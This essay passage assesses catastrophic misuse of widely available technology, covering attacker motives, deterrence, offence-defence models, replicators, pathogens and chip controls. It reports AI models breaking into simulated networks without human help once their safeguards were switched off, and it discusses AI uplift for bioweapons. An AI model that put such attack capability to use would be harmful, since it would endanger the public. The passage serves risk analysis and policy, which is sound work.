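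These results depend on r, which nobody knows, and using an average of its possible values can be badly misleading. Suppose there are a million holders and no defences, and r is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. The average is about one in two million, which implies almost no chance of avoiding disaster for a century. But if the lower value is right, the chance is about 90 percent, so the overall chance is about 45 percent. Anyone who uses this formula to predict disaster confidently therefore needs to be confident about people's motives.

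### Who wants mass destruction

Very few people seem to want everyone dead. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) points out that someone who deliberately caused human extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else to die too. Most terrorists don't meet both conditions, because their goals require people and places to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have won Northern Ireland by destroying the world. States also usually want to survive.

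Torres lists several kinds of people who might be exceptions. Some religious groups believe that the world must end before God can save it. A few radical environmentalists regard humanity as a plague, and some philosophers hold that reducing suffering is all that matters, which might seem to favour a world with nobody in it. Torres worries most about the number of people with private grievances, such as school shooters who want to kill as many people as possible before dying. Torres thinks the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button. That is a guess, since hating one's school is very different from wanting to kill everyone on Earth.

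The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known group to combine an apocalyptic creed with a serious attempt to get weapons of mass destruction. It had money and trained scientists, and it expected a third world war. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and making up to 5,000 ill, by Torres's figures. It had also pursued biological weapons but is not known to have killed anyone with them. The cult expected its own members to survive Armageddon, so it did not want everyone dead. Torres found no notable group that wanted to destroy both itself and the rest of humanity.

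One person has since come close to holding that combination of wishes. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, after writing about "sterilizing this planet of the disease we call life". The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) connects him to a fringe movement that opposes bringing new life into the world. He had a motive to end all life but only a homemade bomb, which, according to Lawfare, injured four people and killed no one but him.

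American police figures give a rough idea of how many people plan ordinary attacks. In September 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told lawmakers that the bureau had stopped 1,100 people from carrying out terrorist attacks on American soil in 18 months (IANS, *FBI stopped 1,100 potential attackers*, 2026). That is about two people per million Americans a year, close to the rate in the table. Presumably very few of them hoped to kill millions. If one in a thousand did, r would be about two in a billion. A million randomly chosen holders would then produce a yearly risk of only about 0.2 percent, even with no defences. If all eight billion people held the power, there would be about 17 attempts a year.

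We can't get q from Patel's figure, because it leaves out attackers whom the FBI missed and may include people who would never have acted. In November the bureau reported more than 1,474 open cases of what it calls nihilistic violent extremism, up about 85 percent this year. IANS's *US: FBI reports 85 pc rise in 'nihilistic' extremism cases* (2026) notes that these are investigations, not attacks. Some of the cases involve networks that blackmail vulnerable people online, so we may learn little from the rise about how many people want mass death.

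Past attacks could also understate the danger, since people rarely plan things they consider impossible. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare and feeble mostly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. We cannot test this directly, but the failures of Aum's biological programme show that at least one group had the motive years before it had the ability.

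Holders with good intentions also add to r, because they can cause accidents. Torres mentions an American government laboratory that contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain. If professionals make such mistakes under supervision, a million hobbyists would probably make more. Training and safer equipment could reduce how much accidents add to r.

### Copycats and deterrence

Real attempts are not independent, because members of a group act together and people copy attacks they have seen on the news. Suppose there is one attempt a year on average. If attempts are independent, 63 percent of years will have at least one. If they come in bursts of ten, about once a decade, only about 10 percent of years will have any. Bursts are better for civilisation if a single successful attack would destroy it, because there are fewer dangerous years, but worse if it could recover from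 one attack but not from ten at once.

The first success would probably also raise r. Bostrom expects mass destruction to become more tempting once somebody has done it, because everyone would then know it was possible.

Deterrence would prevent many attacks but might still leave a large chance of at least one. Suppose that, on average, 100 of a million holders would attack each year for money, revenge or politics, and one more would attack regardless of the consequences. If the police could identify every attacker, the threat of punishment might stop all 100. The expected number of attacks would fall from 101 to one, but the chance of at least one would still be 63 percent. Kaplan's standoff has the same weakness.

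Police can still stop people they cannot deter. Groups have to recruit, buy equipment and trust their members, which gives investigators more chances to catch them. A lone attacker with a self-contained tool would give investigators fewer chances, and an accident might happen without warning.

### Bombs that are moderately hard to make

Sotos's model treats the first successful attack as final and ends there. Bostrom's variants of the "easy nukes" scenario show how much this assumption matters.

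Bostrom considers civilisation clearly vulnerable if anyone could make a portable hydrogen bomb in an afternoon at the kitchen sink. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, that might not be enough to devastate civilisation. Most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. But if the same five people could spend that year making a biological weapon that would kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years under present conditions.

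The difficulty is the same in the last two cases, but people can learn from the first attack in only one of them. Killing 15 percent of humanity would take about 1,200 attacks that each killed a million people. At one attack a year, that would take 1,200 years, and governments would respond well before then. If the number of attacks doubled every year, it would take just over ten years. The economic threshold might be reached sooner, because people would abandon cities long before most cities had been hit.

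Governments do respond to attacks. Japanese police raided Aum's premises within days of the subway attack and arrested its leader two months later, so the cult never managed another attack on that scale. But the police faced one organisation at known addresses. In the story of easy nukes, Bostrom expects the destruction of a few cities to create the political will for drastic measures, but governments struggle because the materials, such as glass and batteries, are everywhere.

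A moderately destructive weapon could become much more dangerous if someone had a fabricator with high closure, because they might make hundreds of bombs before being caught. With low closure, they would have to buy parts, which would attract attention, or settle for a few bombs.

### Having a tool and using it well

The formula counts every holder as able to carry out an attack, but some people who download a design may be unable to build it, and others may build a weapon that fails. If only one in a thousand could carry out an attack, a million owners would be no more dangerous than a thousand capable ones, and the yearly chance in the undefended example would fall from 63 percent to 0.1 percent.

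Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled this gap for biological risks in *Who Should We Fear More*. In their model, an attacker must complete a chain of independent steps. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but weak actors greatly outnumber strong ones.

Suppose that a strong actor has a 95 percent chance of completing each step and a weak one has a 50 percent chance, and that there are 10,000 weak actors for every strong one. If everyone tries and an attack takes 20 steps, the strong actor succeeds 36 percent of the time. All the weak actors together produce only about 0.01 successes on average, so a successful attack is nearly 40 times as likely to come from the strong actor. If an attack takes ten steps, the strong actor succeeds 60 percent of the time, but the weak actors together produce almost ten successes on average, about 16 times as many as the strong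 actor.

In this way, a tool that automates part of the work could suddenly make the number of actors matter, though it might also change very little. Sandberg and Nelson found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most, so automating nine easy steps helps an attacker much less than automating the hard one.

People have long expected amateurs to overcome these difficulties. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, traces the fear to a 2003 article that said the home molecular laboratory was not far off. A 2008 article described a future in which nearly anyone of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage. The 2014 paper listed the danger from amateur biologists among the "myths" of the field. No amateur has caused a pandemic since, but these forecasts and the criticism of them came before AI systems that could give amateurs expert advice.

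Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson accept that AI companies are right to work on pandemics. But in a passage reprinted in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they complain that the field focuses on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and organised groups. Their complaint fits the 20-step case, where a few capable actors pose most of the risk. It would be weaker if there were fewer difficult steps.

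### Whether individuals have become deadlier

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *Myth of the Lone Villain* (2012) that the number of people one person can kill alone has not changed for centuries. Weapons experts he asked put the number at several hundred, and fire, poison or a sunken ship could kill hundreds long ago. We might expect the number to have risen if technology were steadily giving individuals more destructive power.

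Larger attacks need more people. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed about 150 people each, or fewer per person if we count their supporters. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people to make bombs that killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or at most about three per employee. Kelly thinks that more powerful weapons need more cooperation, and that each extra person might refuse or object. In a later update to his essay, he says AI might replace these helpers, but other people could use the same AI to identify and stop the attacker.

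If we count everyone who built a weapon, we can overlook how few people it takes to use one. Tens of thousands of people made the Hiroshima bomb possible, but a bomber crew of twelve dropped it. Open-weight models could separate makers from users even further. The refusals Kelly relies on would have to happen at the company releasing the model, before anyone knew who would use it.

Robin Hanson used Kelly's claim in his reply to Bostrom. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, noted that many people in technology believed small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but he had never seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also quoted Sandberg, who found that an index of weapon lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. However, nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were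 about equally lethal per dollar, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

Some evidence points the other way. *Exponential growth in weapons lethality and the possibility of civic life* reports that American mass shootings have become more frequent and deadlier overall, and argues that at some point ordinary city life could not continue. But it says that no later shooting had killed as many people as the one in Las Vegas in 2017, which killed about 60, far below Bostrom's threshold.

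Hanson's challenge is a good answer to the claim that individuals are already far more dangerous than they used to be. It is less effective against Bostrom, whose black ball could be a sudden break from the past. The largest conventional bombs of the Second World War held a few tonnes of explosive, while the Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tonnes. Extrapolating from earlier bombs would not have predicted that jump. But the jump took one of the largest industrial projects in history, so it doesn't show an individual suddenly gaining such power.

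Hanson's other objections concern what people would do if they believed Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that he would say almost nothing about the dangers of stronger government because people already knew them well. Hanson replied that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government in the far future should look just as hard for new dangers. He cited the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law" and argued that some unlikely disasters call for more government and others for less, and that we have no good way to weigh them. He also thought that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and gave the policy response to nanotechnology as an example. Hanson suggested making government work better, so that it has more benefits and fewer drawbacks.

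These objections show that a thought experiment is a poor basis for permanent new powers when nobody knows N, r or q to within a factor of a thousand, though they don't show that the world is safe. The case for such powers would be much stronger if someone identified a particular technology that ordinary people could soon use to kill on a vast scale.

The physicist Michael Nielsen calls the optimistic alternative the "Friendly World Hypothesis". This is the claim that we are extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as limited as they are now. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he treats the Friendly and Vulnerable World Hypotheses as ends of a range. He once thought that the laws of physics and the level of technology determined where we are on that range, but changed his mind.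 Whether a new pathogen can cause a pandemic, for example, also depends on how well people's immune systems can make antibodies against it, so the same act could cause a catastrophe in one population and a minor outbreak in another.

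## Whether defence can keep pace with attack

The danger from a million people owning fabricators depends heavily on the share of attacks that defences stop, and that share could rise as the tools improve. Defenders can use fabricators and AI too, and they usually have more of both. If someone prints a hundred armed drones, the police can print ten thousand interceptors. On this view, most attacks would fail, however many people could attempt them.

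Having more production capacity helps defenders less when they have to spread it across many places. Suppose a government has 1,000 times as much capacity as an attacker but has to protect 10,000 equally important places. If it cannot tell which one the attacker will choose, it can put only a tenth as much capacity at each place as the attacker can use against one. If it learns the place in advance, it can use its full advantage of 1,000 to 1 there. Defenders therefore need either good warning or enough capacity to protect every place.

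### What the balance measures

The offence–defence balance is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing or limiting it. For land war, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Critics had complained that scholars could not agree on a definition and that nobody could measure the balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann thought the critics exaggerated the difficulty.

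The balance between attack and defence is harder to measure when attackers want many different things. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, describes several reasonable ways to judge who has the advantage in computer attacks, including what each side spends, how much damage attacks do and how much inconvenience defenders put up with. These measures can lead to different conclusions. Defenders spend heavily on security, which suggests that attack is easy, yet computer attacks played a fairly limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Estimates of what offensive operations cost also differ by a factor of a million. Lohn concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that asking what would shift the advantage is more useful.

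The war in Ukraine has not settled the matter either. According to *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, three years of campaigns there had given support both to people who thought attack had the advantage and to people who thought defence did.

Easier attack may also not always be worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to fight. They do best when defence is much easier than attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then need large arsenals to deter each other and any war is large. When attack has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and cheaper. This offers little reassurance if the attacker is a private person who wants to kill as many people as possible.

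### When growth on both sides helps defence

If the balance between attack and defence were fixed at 3 to 1, spending $300 million would beat spending $100 million, just as $3 million would beat $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, did not assume a fixed balance and asked what happens when both sides invest more. Weapons that build further weapons raise the same question, since they would multiply everyone's arsenal.

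In one of their models, an attacker invades across a border with ten crossings. The attacker loses two soldiers for each defender it meets, and neither side can usefully put more than 1,000 soldiers at one crossing. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. If each side has 1,000 soldiers, the attacker sends all of them to one crossing, meets 100 defenders and gets 800 through. With 2,000 soldiers each, 1,200 get through. With 4,000 each, only 800 do. With 5,000 each, nobody gets through, because every crossing has 500 defenders, enough to stop the 1,000 soldiers the attacker can usefully send there.

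Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in the search for software flaws. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not found. If a program has N flaws, each side finds a random selection of them, and one unit of effort finds one flaw, the attacker can expect to have

S = A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. A and D are the efforts of attacker and defender, and neither is larger than N. The table sets N at 100. Its middle column assumes that both sides make the same effort, and its last column gives the effort an attacker would need to expect five usable flaws.

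| Defender's effort | Usable flaws if the attacker matches it | Attacker's effort needed for five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 80 | 16 | 25 |
| 95 | 4.75 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | impossible |

When both sides spend more, the attacker benefits at first, because there are many gaps to exploit, and the defender benefits later, once it can cover them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. Germany invaded through Belgium, where there was no line, and cost seems to have been one reason for the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed it.

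The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every route and a fully covered route is safe. Missile defence probably doesn't meet both conditions. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, an average of one missile in an attack of ten gets through, but about 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. Firing three interceptors at each missile would cut that 100 to one, but the defender would need four per missile to get the same result against 10,000. A solid wall of interceptors might solve the problem in theory, but the interceptors would get in each other's way.

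Drones may be different because they can hover, coordinate and fight several attackers in turn. A large enough defensive swarm might fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

These models support the optimistic claim only in the long run. A world that ends up with strong defences may first pass through a period when attack is easier than it is now and many owners could attack. The scarcity of parts that limits private arsenals could also prolong this period. If both sides run out of chips when defenders have covered only half the places they need to protect, growth stops with the other half still exposed.

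### How long a head start lasts

Defenders may also have better tools than attackers, at least for a while. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, examine what happens as AI becomes cheaper to train. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training, f_h converts money into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. A given level of performance then costs less, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. The richest developers benefit from this too, so they tend to reach each new capability first while others catch up with the old ones.

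The cost of training an AI model can fall quickly. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. If a dangerous capability initially cost $100 million to train and the cost fell at that rate, someone with $100,000 could train it after a little over five years. They would not have to wait if the developer released the model's weights or a thief stole them.

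A head start protects other people only if

L > t1 + t2 + t3

where L is the time before the capability reaches someone who would misuse it, t1 is the time defenders take to notice the danger, t2 the time to develop a defence and t3 the time to put it into use. Developers may miss a dangerous capability unless they test for it, and may have no commercial reason to build the defence. A defensive AI might also need legal permission to work on sensitive networks.

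The leading developers' advantage can shrink if a task has a performance ceiling, because smaller developers can catch up once better models stop being more useful. The leaders could still run more copies, but Pilz and colleagues warn that in some fields neither better models nor more copies may be enough for defence. For example, an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

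Some defences take much longer to develop and install than others. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares software with locks. A company can often write a software patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. But when a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems in 2003, building owners could fully fix it only by giving up master keys. The paper also argues that a published finding most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but could not have discovered it themselves. An open-weight model could greatly enlarge that group by supplying some of the skill.

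### Replicating machines

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed defending against dangerous replicators with "active shields", automated defences with built-in limits to stop anyone from using them to attack. He compared them to white blood cells. Tiny machines would patrol the environment and destroy replicators that did not belong there. Defenders could build the shields in factories beforehand, so the shields, unlike their targets, would not need to find raw materials and copy themselves in the wild.

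Drexler recognised that the shields would have to beat whatever an intelligent enemy might design. He suggested that researchers play both sides of an arms race in the laboratory until they knew what a reliable defence required. Joy objected that such a shield would itself be extremely dangerous, because it might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living world. Rival states would also worry that a shield that could destroy machines anywhere might destroy theirs.

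In 2000 Freitas calculated whether replicators that fed on living things would be noticed before they did great damage. He thought the smallest plausible machine might copy itself in about 100 seconds, and that its descendants could in theory consume the biosphere in about three hours. But they would give off a lot of heat that could be detected. He assumed they would use about 100 million joules for each kilogram of matter they converted. At that rate, a kilogram of machines that doubled every 100 seconds would give off about a megawatt, as much as 500 household heaters. If they doubled once a week, a kilogram would give off only about 165 watts.

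Faster replicators are therefore easier to detect. Freitas calculated that they would need about 20 months to finish if they warmed the planet by about 4°C, which was close to what he considered immediately detectable. Slower ones would need many years, and people could find them by sampling the environment directly. He recommended constant infrared monitoring from satellites and a long research programme on countermeasures.

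Early detection does not guarantee enough time to respond. With unlimited food, one kilogram of machines that doubled every 100 seconds would become about 69 billion kilograms in an hour. In practice, machines in the middle of a patch would run out of food, so the patch could grow only at its edge. If the edge moved at one metre a second, it would be 3.6 kilometres from the centre after an hour, which would be a local disaster. An attacker who had secretly built up machines in many places would be much harder to stop. For this case, Freitas proposed regular searches for hidden populations.

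The heat argument is weaker for private owners of factories. A nanofactory that used the same energy per kilogram and made a kilogram of weapons a day would give off about 1,200 watts, roughly as much heat as a small electric heater, and no satellite would pick that out in a city.

### Pathogens

A contagious pathogen favours the attacker because it multiplies in the people it infects, while defenders have to protect a whole population with vaccines and equipment that do not copy themselves. AI could increase the attacker's advantage. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

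Vaccines usually arrive late. Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was extremely fast by earlier standards, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, hopes to reduce the time to 100 days. But suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases and each case leads to three more within five days. If nobody changed their behaviour, the outbreak would run out of people to infect in less than 90 days. Decades of work have not produced a vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV.

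Earlier detection would help if people then acted to slow the disease. If cases double every four days, a system that detects the disease when one person in 10,000 has it gives about 13 days more warning than one that detects it at one in 1,000. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage without waiting for patients to see a doctor.

Masks and air filters can do that before anyone has identified the pathogen. Let R0 be the number of people each case would infect without protection, a the share of infectious particles that a mask stops on the way out, and b the share that another person's mask stops on the way in. If infections fall in proportion to the particles people inhale, each case infects

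R = R0 × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

people. If R0 is 3 and masks stop half the particles each way, R is 0.75. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases then dies out, usually within about twenty rounds of infection. If R is 1.2, the twentieth round still has only about 3,800 new cases, which gives vaccine makers a chance to catch up.

Contagion therefore also gives defenders an opportunity. An outbreak shrinks whenever R, the average number of people each case infects, is below 1, so defenders can succeed without protecting every person perfectly or stopping every attacker. If they keep R below 1, a hundredth release would die out like the first. By contrast, a missile defence that stops 99 percent of missiles still lets more through as the number of attackers grows, and each one that gets through may destroy its target.

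It is difficult to use the protection widely enough. If masks cover only half of all contacts, R in this example is about 1.9 and the disease keeps spreading. People get tired of wearing masks. Filters in buildings don't require constant effort, but they do need money and maintenance. Fabricators could make both cheaply. Masks and filters would be less useful against a disease that spreads through food, insects or physical contact, or one that attacks crops.

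### Software

Computer security offers the best current evidence on whether defence can keep pace, because attackers and defenders already use much the same AI. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the network in the hardest simulation in every completed run, without human help, although the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

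GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts (also reported in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions helped the attacker, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

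*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, covers tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

These tests measure attacks on a network that stays the same, so they don't show what would happen if its owner had first used an equally good model to search for flaws. The number of flaws that companies are fixing provides evidence on that. In November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts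 had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws that attackers exploited.

Three weeks later, the NCSC said that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used cheap open-weight models, or bought access to models illegally, and combined them with software that security teams had designed to test their own defences. They exploited known weaknesses that defenders had already had a chance to fix, so a better tool for finding flaws would not have been enough to protect them.

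We can add this to Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Suppose defenders fix only a share g of the flaws they find. If both sides put in effort x, the attacker can expect

S = x × (1 − g × x/N)

usable flaws. This reaches its highest point at x = N/(2g). If g is one half or less, that point lies at or beyond N, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker all the way until both have found everything. With 100 flaws and g at 0.5, the attacker ends up with 50. If defenders fix 90 percent, the attacker's total peaks at about 28 and then falls to 10. The later advantage for defence therefore depends on repair as well as discovery.

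*Core Collapse*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, makes a similar argument without quantifying it. It recommends stronger barriers inside systems, arguing that defenders probably cannot patch flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that models in which defence eventually wins assume that companies invest in it.

Barriers work well together if they are independent. If an attacker has to pass six barriers and each stops nine attempts in ten, about one attempt in a million succeeds. If AI makes attackers faster and each barrier then stops only eight in ten, about 64 in a million succeed, though three more barriers would bring the expected number below one. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that small changes in the relative speed of attack and defence can matter as much as exponential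 changes in the number of attacks. Defenders can slow attacks down by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions, and attackers often have to move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

Using AI is also riskier for defenders than for attackers. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can usually try again, but a hospital whose AI shuts down the wrong machine may harm a patient. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, so attacks would probably grow as automated defences struggled to keep up (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). Defenders may still get the strongest models first, which could favour them. If both sides use similar models, both will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defence in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

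### Defensive acceleration and its critics

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks people can deliberately shift the balance towards defence. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means developing technologies that protect people faster than those that help attackers. His examples include air filtration, early detection of disease and more secure software. He argues, partly on political grounds, that where defence is easy, people can live safely near others they do not trust without giving one authority power over everybody. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains help defend it, as one model.

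*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that AI often favours attack, especially in biology and against critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, and that broad access to AI would therefore not strengthen defence enough. A cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Infrastructure operators may leave known software flaws open for years because they cannot interrupt the service or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. An attacker needs only one flaw that the operator has missed. The paper also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme begun in the 1980s to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles, which cost a great deal and never produced a shield that could stop every missile.

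They accept that attack does not have the advantage everywhere and that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. They would spread technologies widely where defence has the advantage, and restrict those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. Buterin could accept much of this and still object that it treats the advantage as fixed. Operators can replace old software, and filters can make a pathogen much less dangerous. Missile defence is a poor guide to software or pathogens, because Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis suggests that growth on both sides continues to favour the missiles.

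Timing is a harder problem for Buterin. People can download a model in hours, but it may take decades to replace the control systems of a power grid. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC expects that attacks using AI will reach critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. Barnett and Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. Investment in defence might eventually change that, but attackers can act before it does.

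The 2026 evidence supports Hendrycks and colleagues on neglected systems, where attackers are using AI to exploit weaknesses that defenders already knew about. It supports them less clearly on well-maintained software, where companies are fixing flaws at record rates. In biology, much depends on whether people install protection before they need it, and no country has done so on nearly the scale needed.

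Buterin has since accepted that defenders might need more time. In January 2025 he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, if weaker measures were not enough. A year or two is longer than the 100 days vaccine developers are aiming for, but probably too short to refit most of a country's buildings.

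## How governments could keep the tools in check

Vaccines, air filters and safer control systems take months or decades to put in place, so anyone relying on them needs dangerous tools to spread slowly. Governments can slow the spread by controlling an ingredient, requiring locks in the machines, licensing users, screening orders or keeping knowledge secret. They can also catch people who misuse the tools. They already do some of this with guns, DNA, drones and AI, which gives us evidence of how well these measures work.

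### Whether governments would act in time

A government has a selfish reason to act early. If private individuals could match its weapons, it could no longer enforce its laws, so even a bad government should want to prevent that.

In the 2013 conversation published by MIRI, Karnofsky said that when people had agreed to hold back from a dangerous technology, the government had often taken control of it. He also thought it was not hard to win powerful people's support once someone could say a technology had military implications.

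Szilard's campaign to warn about the nuclear chain reaction led Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, who paid attention, but Yudkowsky expected a modern president to ignore such a letter. Karnofsky and Amodei answered that even far-fetched fears about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had received some attention, and that NASA took asteroids seriously. Yudkowsky thought that officials respond to dangers they can easily understand. He ranked asteroids as the easiest to understand, followed by climate change, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI, though he considered asteroids much less of a threat than climate change.

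He was too pessimistic about AI. Britain and the United States now have government institutes that test new models, and in December 2026 an American agency asked two companies, one of them led by Amodei, to pause a line of research. But officials took these dangers seriously only after companies had built systems that demonstrated them, and a response at that stage would come late for a machine that can copy itself in hours.

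In *The Future of Violence* (2015), the legal scholars Benjamin Wittes and Blum make the fullest argument that the state can adapt. They ask how to govern a world in which anyone can attack anyone from anywhere. They start from Hobbes's case for a ruler and warn that governments that cannot protect people will lose their legitimacy. An earlier essay by Wittes, *Innovation's Darker Future* (2010), opens with an imaginary graduate student who secretly recreates smallpox in a university laboratory around 2025 and makes it deadlier. Nobody is publicly known to have done this.

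Wittes and Blum still expect states to remain the main providers of security. According to American University's *Book Review*, they think only states have both the ability to disrupt and deter such attacks and an incentive to cooperate across borders. They recommend wider surveillance, built-in safety features like the airbags in cars, and legal liability for software makers. They compare surveillance to the patrols on Roman roads, which let people travel safely even though robbers used the roads too. A government could abuse these powers, but Wittes and Blum reply that people who live in fear of each other are not free either.

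*The Future of Violence* is weakest on attacks across borders, where the attacker may live under a government that does not care. American University's reviewer notes that international police bodies such as Interpol mostly pass information between national forces, and that the book does not explain how they could do more. The reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly says the book relies too heavily on international law, but accepts that new technology can strengthen states as well as individuals.

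Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, is less hopeful about agreements between states. By the end of 2021, governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for eight years and had barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks. Trager argues that this is because arms control does not usually happen when it limits the power of powerful countries. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons were easier to reach because some powerful countries thought they already had better weapons, and the Soviet Union still broke the biological weapons treaty on a large scale.

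The same explanation partly supports the optimists, because a government loses no military power by disarming its own citizens. Trager suggests that a few states could keep a dangerous technology, stop it spreading and promise protection to countries that go without it. The nuclear powers have done roughly this since the 1960s.

### Choke points

A choke point is an input, supplier or piece of knowledge that a production process needs and an authority can control. The best-known example is the plutonium or enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, which only large, conspicuous plants can make. Eight decades after the first test, nine states have nuclear weapons and no private group has built one. Even so, enrichment technology has spread between states, because the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

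Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because few companies can make them. A seller would need a licence that names the buyer, and owners would have to report every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there. The chips could also help enforce the rules by shutting down if they were in the wrong country or if their owner failed to renew their authorisation. A chip can estimate its location from how long signals take to travel between it and known landmarks. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply returns within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the landmark.

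They don't claim that this would stop all smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. A terrorist group would find it harder than a state to build and hide a large data centre, so smuggling on this scale would help private attackers less than it would help states.

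Controlling an input fails when the input is common. Makers of synthetic drugs use industrial chemicals with many legitimate buyers, and decades of controls have not kept fentanyl scarce. It also fails when people can get the same result another way. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that monitoring large data centres is not enough, because better algorithms and computing spread over many small sites could also produce dangerous models.

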